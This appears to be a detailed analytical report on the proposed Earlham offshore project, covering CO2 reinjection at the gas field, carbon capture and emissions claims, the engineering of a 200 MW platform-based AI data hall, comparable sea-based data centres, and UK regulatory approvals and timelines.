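The main risk to production is breakthrough, in which the injected carbon dioxide takes a short cut to the production wells. Carbon dioxide then circulates through the platform while methane stays behind in the rock. Oldenburg and Benson, in *CO2 Injection for Enhanced Gas Production and Carbon Sequestration*, report that the first published simulations, based on a typical Dutch gas reservoir, found only a limited gain in production for this reason. They still thought the method deserved a fair evaluation.

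#### The test at K12-B

An actual Dutch field, K12-B, has since provided measurements. It lies about 150 km northwest of Amsterdam, in sandstone of the same group as Earlham's, and its gas contains 13% carbon dioxide. The operator, Gaz de France, had always separated the carbon dioxide on the platform and released it into the air. In 2004 the company began injecting it underground instead, and K12-B became the first site in the world to return carbon dioxide to the reservoir it came from.

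The second test, in 2005, had the same layout as the Earlham plan, with two production wells and one injection well. The operator injected about 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and added a kilogram each of two tracers, chemicals that show when injected gas reaches the production wells, according to *Enhanced gas recovery testing in the K12-B reservoir by CO2 injection* (van der Meer, Kreft and colleagues, 2009). *CO2 Injection in the Nearly Depleted K12-B North Sea Gas Field* (Arts, van der Meer and colleagues, 2008) reports that the tracers reached one production well after 130 days and the other after 463.

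So little of the injected carbon dioxide came back in 2005 that van der Meer and colleagues could not detect an effect on the volume of gas, and their simulation predicted that the amount would rise slowly. But they also found no clear improvement in gas production, probably because the operator was injecting only about a tenth of the volume that the two wells produced. At Earlham the two volumes would be about equal, so injection should support the pressure much more, but the risk of breakthrough should also be much greater.

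The simulation at K12-B predicted the first breakthrough almost to the day, which suggests that engineers can forecast breakthrough accurately if they know the reservoir. They knew K12-B from eight wells and nearly two decades of production. For Earlham, Orcadian has two wells from the 1990s and one short test. But Orcadian describes about 95% of Earlham's reservoir interval as good sandstone, while K12-B has many layers of shale and thin, very permeable streaks that the researchers expected to carry the carbon dioxide. The gas may therefore spread more evenly through Earlham, but nobody will know until the wells have run for a while.

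The safety record at K12-B is reassuring. *History of K12-B* (Vandeweijer, 2016) reports 12 years of injection without a major incident, and measurements in the injection well showed no serious problems. But the field had by then taken in only a little over 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Earlham would have to inject more than that every month. Vandeweijer thought a full-scale unit at K12-B would be only 10 to 20 times the size of the test equipment, whereas Earlham's would handle at least 80 times as much carbon dioxide as the test equipment did.

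Breakthrough would also have a different effect at Earlham. The only customer is a power station designed for gas high in carbon dioxide, so there is no gas network to reject it. But the methane content would fall further below 50%, when a turbine that could run on the gas was already hard to find, and Orwell has no gas to spare for raising it. The capture plant would also have to capture the returning carbon dioxide again.

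### The Scope 3 claim

Scope 3 emissions come from others using a company's product, which for Orcadian Energy means burning its gas. In December 2024 Orcadian said Earlham's Scope 3 emissions would be less than 5% of those from a conventional gas development that supplies a power station without carbon capture. In July 2026 it said less than 10%. It gave no calculation for either figure.

Because Earlham's gas contains carbon dioxide, meeting the claims takes a higher capture rate than it would with conventional gas. Suppose a conventional field's gas produces 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned. The same amount of methane from Earlham and Orwell also produces 100 tonnes, but it brings about 92 more from the reservoir. If all 192 tonnes go through the turbine and the plant captures 95%, nearly 10 tonnes escape, which just meets the 2026 claim. Meeting the 2024 claim would take more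 than 97% capture.

If the operator instead removed all of the reservoir's carbon dioxide before combustion and lost none of it, capturing 95% of the carbon dioxide in the exhaust would leave 5 tonnes. The design change could therefore explain why Orcadian doubled its figure, although the company has not said so.

A 95% capture rate is plausible in principle, since Capsol and Ocean-Power both quote it, but sustaining it all year is harder. If the capture plant achieved exactly 95%, the turbines could run without it for only about 20 hours a year before emissions passed the 10% limit. At 99%, they could run without it for about 15 days. The servers need power when the capture plant is down for maintenance, so the operator would have to build spare capture capacity, shut down computers or accept higher emissions.

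The claim also appears to compare the two projects by the gas they burn. A comparison per unit of electricity would be less favorable to Earlham. A good combined-cycle station on land converts around 55% of the heat in its gas into electricity. If Earlham converted 40%, its emissions per unit of electricity at 95% capture would be about 13% of that station's, which would still be a large reduction. Without capture, Earlham would emit about as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a coal-fired station, so the capture plant has to work from the start.

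## The data hall on a platform

Orcadian wants to put 200 MW of AI computers on a platform linked by a bridge to the power station. Cooling the computers, protecting them from salt and connecting them to shore would take a lot of equipment, but companies already do similar things in the North Sea. Keeping the computers running from a single power station, with no grid as backup, is harder. The data center would also be far larger than the biggest one at sea that appears to be operating, which has a capacity of 2.3 MW.

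### A thousand racks and their heat

AI computers come in racks, cabinets that each hold dozens of processors working as one machine. Nvidia's 2025 racks, with 72 processors each, drew about 130 kW, and its 2026 generation, Vera Rubin, draws roughly 200 kW. Orcadian's 200 MW would power about 1,500 of the older racks or 1,000 of the newer ones. Storage and network equipment would take perhaps a tenth of that power, leaving enough for 65,000 to 100,000 processors. The racks would weigh about 2,000 tonnes, which a large North Sea platform can carry, but the pumps, transformers, batteries and steel around them would probably weigh much more.

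Fans cannot cool racks like these efficiently, so Orcadian wants direct-to-chip cooling. The liquid from the processors would pass through a heat exchanger and give up its heat to seawater through a thin wall that keeps the two liquids separate. The seawater side needs metal that resists corrosion, such as titanium, and some way to stop mussels and barnacles from growing in the pipes.

The project assessment for an undersea data center at Lingang, off Shanghai, allows it to discharge 150 liters of seawater a second, about 5°C warmer than it went in, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc thử nghiệm trung tâm dữ liệu dưới biển*. Lingang has 2.3 MW of capacity, so at the same ratio Earlham would need about 13 cubic meters of cooling water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in a little over three minutes. Lifting that much water to a deck 30 meters above the sea would take about 5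 MW, which is manageable. Letting the water warm by 10°C instead of 5°C would halve the flow.

HiCloud, the company behind Lingang, says a test at sea warmed the water by less than 1°C within two meters of the heat exchanger. Earlham would release nearly 90 times as much heat in one place, so this result is a poor guide to Earlham's effect on marine life.

Some of the heat would still end up in the air. The American company Aikido plans to put liquid-cooled AI processors inside floating wind turbines, but its design still needs air conditioning for parts outside the liquid loop, according to TechRadar's *We have this power from the wind, we have free cooling*. If a tenth of the heat at Earlham escaped the loop, the air conditioning would have to remove 20 MW.

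Cooling with seawater saves energy, but the saving is easy to exaggerate. Li Zhen, a professor at Tsinghua University, says in China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) that cooling takes about a third of the electricity in a conventional data center and only a tenth in an undersea one. But the best data centers on land already use only about 10% more electricity than their computers do. Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) gives Lingang's design figure as 15% more. At that ratio, Earlham's hall would draw 230 MW in total.

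### Salt, crews and new servers

A jacket stands on piles driven into the seabed, so it moves far less than a floating hull, and its decks sit above the waves. The operator would have to seal the hall and supply it with filtered, dried air to keep salt off the electronics. North Sea wind farms already house sensitive power electronics at sea, in the steel converter platforms that prepare their electricity for long cables to shore. Those at Dogger Bank work without a permanent crew. However, converter platforms give off far less heat than a data hall and do not stand next to gas wells. At Earlham, the designers would also have to protect the hall against a gas leak or an explosion on the neighboring platforms.

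Sealing may even make the servers more reliable. Microsoft's Project Natick put 864 servers in a closed capsule on the seabed off Orkney in 2018. Over two years they failed at about one-eighth the rate of comparable servers on land, according to Samoa News' *AI companies look to the ocean*. Microsoft attributes this to less exposure to oxygen, humidity and temperature changes, and to having nobody there to jostle the servers. A hall that technicians walk through would lose part of that advantage.

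So many processors would need frequent attention from technicians. In 2024 Meta reported that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly by faulty hardware. At the same rate, 65,000 processors would produce about 30 interruptions a day. Software can work around many of these, and the operator could install spare servers and leave broken ones until the next visit. But the site is 95 km from Great Yarmouth, about half an hour by helicopter when the weather allows flying, so at least some technicians would probably have to live offshore. Orcadian did not mention living quarters in its July concept.

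Replacing the computers would be a bigger job. AI companies tend to replace servers after about five years, and sometimes sooner. A crane would have to lift about 1,000 new racks off boats and remove the old ones. At 20 racks a day, the deliveries alone would take 50 days of calm weather. The new racks may also not fit the existing pipes and power supplies, as Nvidia has announced racks for 2027 that draw up to 600 kW each.

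If Earlham and Orwell last six and a half to nine years, the gas would run out before the hall could use two full generations of servers. In the fifth year, the owner would have to decide whether to buy a second set with only one and a half to four years of gas left. It could keep the old servers running instead, or buy new ones and move them ashore when the gas ran out.

A platform is still more practical than the seabed because crews can reach a single broken server. Underwater maintenance may require lifting a whole module to the surface, according to MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers*.

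### The cable ashore

Without a power cable, the hall's only physical link to land would be optical fiber. The 95 km distance is not a problem, because light crosses it through glass in about half a millisecond and the signal needs no amplifiers on the seabed. A fiber cable is also much thinner and cheaper than a power cable.

The danger is that an anchor or a fishing trawler cuts the cable. Repairs need a specialized ship and can take weeks, during which the computers would have power but no connection to customers. Two cables on separate routes would reduce the risk. A director of Kalypso Offshore Energy, an American company that plans to lay such cables, has a commercial interest in them, but he is right to say in BIC Magazine's *Kalypso Offshore plans offshore natural gas-to-AI infrastructure partnership* that "an offshore data center is only as good as the cables that connect it".

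Some smaller projects avoid the cable. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reports that the Scottish company Mocean Energy wants to connect its wave-powered servers to land by satellite. Satellites can carry questions and answers for a few racks, but a 200 MW hall would need far more capacity, so Earlham could use them only as an emergency link.

### Power without a grid

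Earlham's power station would need spare turbines, because gas turbines need regular maintenance and sometimes stop without warning, and there would be no grid to supply backup power.

Orcadian has not published the number of turbines, but an example shows how quickly the number of spares grows. Suppose the hall, its cooling and the carbon dioxide equipment together need 250 MW, and each turbine delivers 50 MW, is available 95% of the time and fails independently of the others.

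| 50 MW turbines | Installed capacity | Capacity above the load | Time short of full power each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 MW | none | 83 days |
| 6 | 300 MW | 20% | 12 days |
| 7 | 350 MW | 40% | 33 hours |
| 8 | 400 MW | 60% | 3 hours |

Data centers on land often promise customers 99.99% availability, which allows less than one hour of interruption a year. Even eight turbines would not meet that, although most shortfalls would be mild. With one turbine too few running, the operator would have to switch off or slow down only about a fifth of the computers.

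Smaller turbines need less spare capacity. Thirteen 25 MW machines, 325 MW in total, would do slightly better than seven 50 MW machines, 350 MW in total, and each breakdown would remove less power. Smaller turbines also let the operator match the number of running machines to the load. Crondall Energy (2022) recommended smaller generators for a shared power hub in the North Sea because engines are more efficient near full output. But more machines need more deck space and maintenance, and small turbines are usually less efficient than large ones.

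Spare turbines do not help if something they all depend on fails. A fault in the gas supply could stop them all at once, and a fault in a shared capture plant would force the operator to either shut down or release the carbon dioxide. Backup diesel for the whole hall would be impractical because one day's supply would weigh more than 1,100 tonnes. The platform would more likely carry only enough diesel to shut the computers down safely, keep the crew warm and restart the station.

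Batteries would supply power while a spare turbine starts, which might take ten minutes if it is switched off. Replacing the output of a lost 50 MW turbine for that long would take about 8 megawatt-hours of stored energy. A full day would take 1,200 megawatt-hours, so batteries could not cover a repair.

#### The swings of AI training

The batteries would also have to absorb sudden changes in power demand from AI training. Thousands of processors training a large model calculate at the same time, stop to exchange results, and then start again, so their power demand can repeatedly drop and recover within about a second. If the software crashes, demand can fall all at once. On a national grid, the combined weight of many spinning generators absorbs these changes.

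At Earlham, a few turbines would have to absorb changes in demand. Suppose six 50 MW turbines are running and demand jumps by 80 MW, or 40% of the IT load. The rotating parts might store about 900 megajoules, equal to three seconds of full output. If the fuel valves took a second to respond, the rotors would lose 80 megajoules and slow by about 4.5%. The supply frequency would fall from 50 hertz to below 48, while Britain's grid normally stays within 0.2 hertz of 50. A sudden drop in demand would speed the turbines up, and the operator would have to cut the fuel quickly, which could put out the weak flame from Earlham's gas.

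Batteries or capacitors can smooth these power swings by supplying the peaks and absorbing the surplus. Software can also limit how fast the processors change their power use, or give them dummy calculations during the pauses. Elon Musk's company xAI installed Tesla battery packs at its Memphis data center partly to smooth such swings. However, dummy calculations waste gas, and large lithium batteries can catch fire, which is especially dangerous near a gas platform.

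### Which AI work would suit the site

The usual advice is to put training in remote places. According to Keppel's *Connecting the future*, training is less sensitive to delay than ordinary cloud computing but needs a lot of power. It can also be interrupted, because the software regularly saves its progress and can restart from the last save. Earlham's hall would be large enough to train a substantial model, unlike a few racks on a buoy.

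But training also causes the worst power swings, and one broken server can hold up thousands of others. Batch work, such as processing documents, generating training data and testing models overnight, looks like a better match because each job runs separately and nobody is waiting for the answer. If a turbine stopped, the operator could pause a fifth of the jobs and finish them later.

Live services such as chatbots would also be fast enough, since the fiber would add only a few milliseconds to an answer that takes a second or more. But they need to be reliable, so a company could run them at Earlham only if it had spare computers elsewhere to take over. China Telecom tried something similar in May 2026. According to Caixin Global, it moved computing tasks from Lingang to a data center in Xinjiang more than 4,000 km away and cut the local power load by 75%. Such transfers are still largely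 experimental.

The former partner in the Earlham project would have had to find customers who accepted interruptions, probably at a lower price, or pay for enough spare turbines and computers elsewhere to prevent them.

### What others have put in the sea

No one appears to have come close to 200 MW. The table compares Earlham's first phase with projects whose developers have given a size.

| Project | Power | Status in late 2026 | Number needed for 200 MW |
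|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Natick, seabed off Orkney | about 0.24 MW | Ran from 2018 to 2020; project since dropped | 830 |
| HiCloud's Lingang, first phase | 2.3 MW | Operating since February 2026 | 87 |
| Lingang, both phases | 24 MW | Second phase planned | 8 |
| Keppel, floating in Singapore | 25 MW | Under construction, due in 2028 | 8 |
| Seatrium, barge moored at a jetty | 30 MW | Design approved in principle | 7 |
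| Aikido, floating wind platform off Norway | 0.1 MW | Prototype due by the end of 2026 | 2,000 |
| Panthalassa, wave-powered vessel | about 0.03 MW | Final checks before launch | 6,700 |

Natick is the best known of these, and its low failure rate is encouraging. But it was tiny by current standards, as a single Vera Rubin rack draws nearly as much power as the whole capsule did. Microsoft ended the project in 2024 without explaining why. Samoa News reports outside suggestions that permits were a concern and that Microsoft wanted to upgrade its equipment faster than a sealed capsule allows.

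China has gone further by putting servers underwater. HiCloud has had three server cabins on the seabed off Hainan since 2023, though it once announced plans for 100, according to Soha's *Phát hiện trung tâm dữ liệu 240 triệu USD dưới đáy biển*. At Lingang, it moved the power equipment onto a platform above the water and put the servers in a 1,950-ton cabin below. The part of Lingang in operation has a capacity of 2.3 MW, according to Zhang (2026) in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*. The 24 MW given in Tom's Hardware's *China says world's first offshore wind-powered underwater data center* is the planned total, and Caixin Global wrote in June that the second phase had yet to break ground. HiCloud has also agreed to work on a 500 MW underwater project, according to Knapp (2026) in *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected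 Power Source*, but nobody has built it.

Besides its direct connection to wind turbines, Lingang has a link to the grid on land and backup diesel generators. If a 2.3 MW demonstration ten kilometers from Shanghai needs three sources of power, a customer could reasonably ask how a 200 MW data center could rely on one.

Keppel's project is the strongest evidence that a large technology company will put its computers on water. It had a hyperscale customer by April, according to w.media's *Singapore's floating data center kicks off construction in Q1 2026* (2026). But the project is one-eighth the size of Earlham's first phase, and Keppel won't finish it until 2028.

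The North Sea projects are at an earlier stage. If Aikido's Norwegian prototype works, the company plans a data center of 10 to 12 MW off the British coast in 2028, with a fiber cable along the seabed, according to TechRepublic's *The Ocean May Be the Next Home for AI Data Centers*. It would have batteries and could draw on the grid in long calm spells. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall, the Dutch company Project Enki and the engineering group ABB are studying data centers connected directly to offshore wind farms. Their work was still in a feasibility phase in July, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *Vattenfall, Dutch AI Infrastructure Company Explore Wind-Powered Offshore Data Centres* (2026). Armada, an American maker of containerized data centers, has a project with the oil company Aker BP to put a unit on a rig. Because that unit's computing is for use on site, investors can learn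 little from it about a hall that sells computing to customers ashore.

Panthalassa comes closest to matching Earlham's independence from the grid. Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around* reports that the company has raised $250 million and that its next vessel, planned for 2027, should generate about 200 kW. Panthalassa can test one small machine, improve it and build more, whereas Orcadian's plan needs wells, a power station, a capture plant and a hall before the first rack can run. The hall would have about eight times the capacity of Keppel's.

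An American plan announced in October would also use stranded offshore gas to power computers, but it would start smaller than Orcadian's. Kalypso and a company called Offshore Data Center have agreed only to evaluate putting modular units on old platforms in the Gulf of Mexico that would otherwise face removal, and those platforms may prove unsuitable. A developer in a hurry might still prefer a few modules on an existing platform to three new platforms in the North Sea, which would fit the reason Orcadian gave for losing its partner.

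## Approvals and the time to first power

Earlham is unlikely to produce electricity before about 2032, even if everything goes well. Orcadian has started only the first of three approval phases, and the other two depend on a design it does not have yet. AI companies have built gas-powered data centers on land in much less time, although in parts of England the wait for a grid connection can also last into the 2030s.

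### From the first report to first gas

The North Sea Transition Authority's *UKCS Development and Production Consent Guidance* (2018), last updated in 2024, divides the process into three phases. In the Assessment Phase, the license holder compares possible schemes and picks one. In the Authorisation Phase, it works out the details and applies for consent. In the Execute Phase, which lasts until the field produces its first gas, it builds the project.

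| Step | What the company provides | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Select Report | The options it considered, and its choice | The license holder | No set time |
| Letter of No Objection | Answers to questions about the report | NSTA | No set time |
| Environmental statement | The project's effects on the environment, for public comment | OPRED, the offshore environmental regulator, for the Energy Secretary | Several months, or much longer if people object or information is missing |
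| Design notification | An early description of the platforms | OMAR, the offshore safety regulator | Three months |
| Field development plan | A full account of the wells, platforms and emissions | NSTA | About one month for the final version |
| Investment decision | A commitment to pay for the project | The companies and their lenders | No set time |
| Construction | A safety case, before anything operates | OMAR | Two and a half to a little over four years |

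In autumn 2026 Earlham was at the top of this table. Orcadian had begun work on its Concept Select Report in July, and when it ended the agreement in October it still described the project as subject to further concept selection, according to OEDigital. None of the November announcements listed by ticker.app mentions the report in its title.

The construction times come from three gas projects in the southern North Sea. IOG took about two and a half years from its investment decision to first gas at Blythe and Elgood, in March 2022. Tolmount took nearly four years and Cygnus a little over four. None included a power station, a capture plant or a data hall.

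In the Concept Select Report, Orcadian has to give the NSTA the costs, revenues and emissions of every option it considered, and justify its choice if another option would emit less. The NSTA also expects companies to consider power from the grid or from renewables, and ways to work with offshore wind farms. Orcadian's 2024 scheme would have shared a cable with Norfolk Boreas, so the company will have to explain why a station without a cable is better. Orcadian also expects to choose a turbine and a capture system as part of this work.

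The wait for the Letter of No Objection varies between projects. The Australian company Hartshead Resources won the license for two southern North Sea gas fields, Anning and Somerville, in 2020 and received its letter in July 2022. That was less time than Orcadian took to start its report. Offshore magazine's *Hartshead Resources clear to start development plan for UK gas fields* (2022) describes a much simpler scheme than Earlham's, with six wells and two normally uncrewed platforms.

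The letter lets the license holder prepare a field development plan, but the NSTA can still refuse the final plan. The letter also does not bind the environmental or safety regulators.

Environmental review is the hardest step to predict. Anyone can comment on an environmental statement, and the NSTA cannot give consent until OPRED, acting for the Energy Secretary, agrees. OPRED can also ask for more information and open a second public consultation. Its record of another current application, *Abbey and Baker Field Development* (2026), has spaces for the dates of both consultations.

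The approval of the Jackdaw gas field gives an idea of the time involved. OPRED asked its operator, Adura, for more evidence in late March, according to Underhill's *A New Direction of Travel For the Jackdaw Gas Field* (2026). The public consultation ran until 10 August, according to AGCC's *Jackdaw consultation opens as Adura urges support for UK energy security* (2026). The government approved the project, which Adura had almost finished building, on 21 October, nearly seven months after OPRED's request. Earlham's review could easily take longer, because its combination of equipment would be unfamiliar to OPRED.

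Review of the final field development plan usually takes only a month because the NSTA has already read the drafts. By then the NSTA also wants evidence that the license holders can afford what they promise, and the government wants financial security for removing the platforms when the field closes. Orcadian could not meet either requirement alone, so it needs a wealthy partner to get consent as well as to build.

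Consent may also cover only part of the field's life. The NSTA normally allows production for between five years and the field's whole life, with shorter periods when it is less sure how the field will perform. Earlham has had only one short well test, so an AI company might have to fill a data hall with computers before it had permission to use all the gas.

### What the data center adds

An ordinary gas field needs most of the approvals above. Orcadian's project needs several more, and some of them have no clear precedent.

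The North Sea Transition Authority (NSTA) would have to agree to the transfer of license P2680 to a subsidiary of Earlham Gigagrid Ltd. This would probably be one of the easier steps, because government policy still allows companies to transfer existing licenses. The NSTA's *Licence extensions* confirms this policy, although the regulator would want to know how the new owner would pay its bills.

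Putting carbon dioxide underground could take much longer to approve. In July Orcadian said the plan depended on "any required carbon storage licence", according to energy-pedia. That wording leaves open whether it needs one. British law requires a license to store carbon dioxide permanently under the seabed. Orcadian could argue that its main purpose is to recover more gas, but its emissions claims also rely on the carbon dioxide staying there. If it needs a license, it will also need a storage permit based on detailed study of the rock and old wells. Eni received a storage license for its Liverpool Bay project in October 2020 and its permits in April 2025. Eni spent part of that time negotiating government support, which Orcadian says it does not want.

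The power station may need its own consent. An offshore generating station of more than 100 MW near England normally requires a development consent order, the planning permission that large wind farms need. It is unclear whether this would apply to a gas-fired station that supplies only the data center next to it. The requirement could delay first power, since the Norfolk Boreas wind farm took two and a half years to go from application to approval.

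NSTA consent covers permanent works for "getting or conveying petroleum", and the data hall would do neither. It would need separate permission unless the regulators treated the three platforms as one project, which they might do because the platforms would share bridges and safety systems. Orcadian named eight bodies it would talk to besides the NSTA, including the Crown Estate, which manages the seabed, and Ofcom, the communications regulator. It did not name the Marine Management Organisation, which licenses most other construction in English waters and would probably have to approve the data cable near the coast. The local authority would decide on the buildings where the cable comes ashore.

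If Orcadian lays a pipeline to bring Orwell's gas to Earlham, it will need a pipeline authorization. The NSTA usually issues the authorization four to six months after receiving a satisfactory application, but rarely before it has approved the field.

The location could also cause delays. License P2680 lies on the boundary with Dutch waters, according to Orcadian Energy. A field that crossed the boundary would need an agreement between the UK and Dutch governments. Even if neither field crosses it, the Netherlands may want a say in plans to inject millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide next to its waters.

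### The Finch ruling and new North Sea fields

In 2024 the UK Supreme Court changed how regulators must assess new oil and gas projects. Campaigner Sarah Finch had challenged Surrey council's approval of an oil well at Horse Hill, near Gatwick Airport, because the council had not considered the emissions from burning the oil. The court ruled in her favour by three to two, Energy Voice reported.

In January 2025 a Scottish judge, Lord Ericht, quashed the approvals for Jackdaw and the Rosebank oil field on the same grounds as the earlier ruling. He let the companies keep working but barred them from producing oil or gas until ministers had made a new decision. He found that the public interest in lawful decisions outweighed the harm that Shell, Equinor and Ithaca said they would suffer as developers, according to The Independent's *Plans to drill UK’s largest untapped oilfield thwarted in court*.

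Government guidance published in June 2025 requires companies to include Scope 3 emissions in their environmental statements, according to The Independent's *New environmental guidance published for halted North Sea oil and gas projects*. The Energy Secretary weighs these emissions against economic and other factors case by case, so high emissions do not automatically rule out a project.

In November 2025 the government decided to grant no new licenses for new fields. Companies can still ask for consent to develop fields they already hold. Earlham is one of these fields, so the ban does not prevent its development.

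The Finch ruling may matter less to Earlham than to an ordinary field because the gas would burn on a platform within the project. An environmental statement could hardly have ignored those emissions even before the ruling. If Orcadian met its target of less than 10% of a conventional development's emissions, the project would release under 0.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over the life of the field. The estimate for Jackdaw is about 23 million tonnes, according to dpa-AFX's *UK Government Approves Jackdaw Gas Field Extraction*.

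But the comparison depends on how reliably the capture plant runs. If it worked only half the time, Earlham would release about 7.7 million tonnes, as much as burning the same amount of methane from an ordinary field without capture. OPRED would have good reason to ask for evidence that the plant can run reliably at sea.

### The case for and against approval

The government justified Jackdaw mainly on energy security grounds, after conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies and raised prices. It expects the field to increase British gas production by about 6% at its peak and to add £2.9 billion to the economy, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Jackdaw Gas Field Gets Green Light*, which reprints the official statement. Ministers accept that the field will not end imports or lower prices. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, argues that refusing new fields increases emissions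 because Britain then imports gas and oil from places that produce them less cleanly.

Opponents reply that Britain should use less of both fuels. The campaign groups Greenpeace and Uplift consider new fields incompatible with the country's climate commitments, and the leader of the Green Party called the Jackdaw decision "climate vandalism". The International Energy Agency has said that keeping warming below 1.5°C rules out new fossil fuel projects beyond existing fields.

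Neither side's usual argument fits Earlham well. The data center would use all of the field's gas, so none would heat homes or replace imports. The project could save gas elsewhere only if an AI company would otherwise have built the same data center in Britain and run it partly on gas-fired electricity from the grid. If the company would otherwise have built in Texas or not at all, Earlham would add to British emissions without improving British energy security.

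Earlham would emit far less than a normal gas-fired data center if the capture plant worked, and it would not compete with homes and factories for grid connections. A minister who wanted more AI computing could find this attractive. Opponents could point out that wind or nuclear power would emit even less, and that approving a gas field for a data center might set a precedent for others without capture.

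The politics are also unsettled. The government has yet to decide on Rosebank, whose consultation drew six times as many responses as Jackdaw's. LBC's *Decision on Rosebank oil field expected to be delayed until 2027* reports that nearly 100 Labour backbenchers have asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to refuse it. On 3 December Burnham promised a decision "soon", according to PoliticsHome's *Government Taking 'Extra Time' To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026). Approval would encourage other developers, but companies had spent over £3 billion on Jackdaw and Rosebank before the government decided on either. Ministers would not face the same pressure to approve Earlham, which has no half-built platform.

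### How long Orcadian can keep the license

It is unclear when license P2680 requires Orcadian to have a development plan. A modern UK license normally has an initial term for exploration, a second term for appraisal and development consent, and a third for production. The initial term can have up to three phases, A to C, each with its own work program.

Orcadian's license, P2680, was one of 29 new licenses offered in May 2024. According to the North Sea Transition Authority's *31 more licences offered in final set of 33rd round awards*, 23 of these began in Phase A or B, two began in Phase C, and four went straight to the second term. Orcadian said when it signed that Earlham needed no further appraisal, so P2680 could be one of the four. But Orcadian did not confirm this in its notice of the award, or give a date by which it must submit a plan or return the license.

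If Orcadian missed the deadline, it probably could not get a new license for Earlham under current policy, and neither could a competitor. However, the NSTA can extend a license if the holder asks at least three months before a term or phase ends, and it has done so for Orcadian before. In November 2025 it extended the license for the Pilot oil field by three years, to 1 December 2028, to allow time for a revised development plan (Gullapalli, 2025, *Orcadian secures three-year extension to Pilot field licence*).

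The Pilot field also shows how slow development can be. An oil company discovered it in 1989, and in March 2026 Orcadian was still helping the operator, Ping Petroleum, prepare a Concept Select Report. Orcadian now has to write the same type of report for Earlham.

### When the power could start

Orcadian gave no date for first power in its July or September announcements. The two timelines below are estimates based on the approval times and construction projects above.

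| Milestone | Best case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| A new partner starts paying for design work | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Orcadian submits the Concept Select Report | Mid-2027 | Early 2029 |
| The NSTA sends a Letter of No Objection | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
| The developers submit the environmental statement | End of 2028 | End of 2031 |
| Regulators give consent and the companies decide to invest | Mid-2029 | Early 2033 |
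| First gas and first power | Mid-2032 | Mid-2037 |

In the best case, Orcadian finds a partner within months and the NSTA accepts the scheme without a major redesign. The developers complete the environmental surveys and most of the engineering in a single year. OPRED asks for little extra information, nobody goes to court, and the carbon dioxide plan either needs no storage permit or gets one quickly. Construction takes three years, which is fast for three platforms and a type of power station that nobody has built at sea. The companies would probably have to reserve turbines before getting consent.

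In the slower case, Orcadian spends another year finding a partner, and the storage permit requires two years of work on the rock and old wells. OPRED then asks for more information, and construction takes as long as it did at Cygnus. None of this would be unusual for a North Sea project. A successful court challenge could add another year or two, as happened at Jackdaw.

Orcadian could try to develop the project in phases, which the NSTA sometimes accepts, especially where the operator needs production experience before it can choose the best method. A first phase of 50 MW would need fewer turbines and a smaller data hall. But it would still need wells, a platform, carbon capture and the same main consents, so it would probably shorten construction by months without taking years off the approvals.

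Even in the best case, the designers would be planning a hall for computers that were not yet available. The site's first servers would arrive in 2032, several generations after those on sale today.

### Gas power on land

Developers on land can move much faster. xAI said it got its first Memphis data center running in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory building and portable gas turbines, but it also got into a dispute with residents over air pollution and permits. In 2025 the American pipeline company Williams took on a project to supply about 400 MW of gas-fired power to Meta's data centers in Ohio, which it planned to finish in the second half of 2026.

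These projects could use ordinary gas from an existing pipeline and turbines that already run on it. They did not have to capture their carbon dioxide, and repair crews could reach them by road.

Many data center operators turn to gas turbines because they face years of waiting for a grid connection, according to Offshore magazine's *Seatrium and Mocean push offshore data center concepts*. But turbine manufacturers now have long order books, and a company that starts today may wait several years for a large turbine. Earlham would face the same wait, with a more difficult fuel and without a completed design.

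An American developer can compare Earlham with projects like these, not only with other British sites.

### The wait for the British grid

Earlham's schedule looks less slow compared with those of some data centers on land in Britain. Computer Weekly's *Hit the north! UK datacentre focus shifts to M62 and points north* counted 119 planned or unfinished data centers in March 2026, with a combined capacity of about 8 GW. Developers expect single-phase projects to take an average of three years to build, and more projects are due to finish in 2030 than in any other year. The largest, a 1 GW campus in Lincolnshire, is due to finish in 2037, though parts will open earlier.

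These are developers' forecasts, and some have already proved wrong because of power shortages. One example is at Loughton, northeast of London, where the British company Nscale planned a data center with Microsoft as its main customer. Nscale announced the project in 2025, and it was due to open in 2027. Ministers then promoted it as the country's largest "sovereign" AI data center. In March 2026 the site was still a scaffolding yard, Mint reported, citing the *Guardian*.

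In October Microsoft ended its agreement. Grid officials had told Nscale that they did not expect to supply the site until the 2030s, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed by Hindustan Times. The *Guardian* attributed Microsoft's departure to concerns about power, but the *Telegraph* gave no reason. Nscale blamed a grid problem affecting all of London and said that its wider relationship with Microsoft remained strong. It is looking for other sources of electricity for Loughton and other sites in Britain.

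The Loughton case supports part of Orcadian's argument. A power station that does not need the grid could be valuable when the grid is full, and Nscale's search shows that British developers want alternatives. If Loughton has to wait until 2032 or later for electricity, Earlham would be no slower in its best case.

But Microsoft left Nscale's site at Loughton, near London, when power was still several years away, even though that site needed no wells drilled or carbon dioxide buried. Microsoft could also go elsewhere, as it is still involved in an Nscale project in Norway. Nscale may be able to connect gas turbines at Loughton to the onshore gas network, and other British sites expect power before 2030. The slow grid makes Earlham more competitive with the worst locations on land, but not with the best.

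OpenAI halted its Stargate data center project in northeast England in April 2026 over high energy costs and regulation, according to The Independent's *OpenAI halts plans for ‘Stargate’ data centre project in England* (2026). Orcadian hopes to avoid high grid prices by generating its own electricity, but its plan would need more approvals than a data center on land.

### Does the timetable explain the termination?

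Orcadian said the agreement did not match the partner's near-term plans, and the timetable makes that easy to believe. In the best case, the partner would have waited almost six years after signing the agreement for its first power. The optional exclusivity period would have ended on 1 March 2027, probably before Orcadian submitted its Concept Select Report. The partner would have had to decide on a deal without knowing whether the NSTA objected to the scheme.

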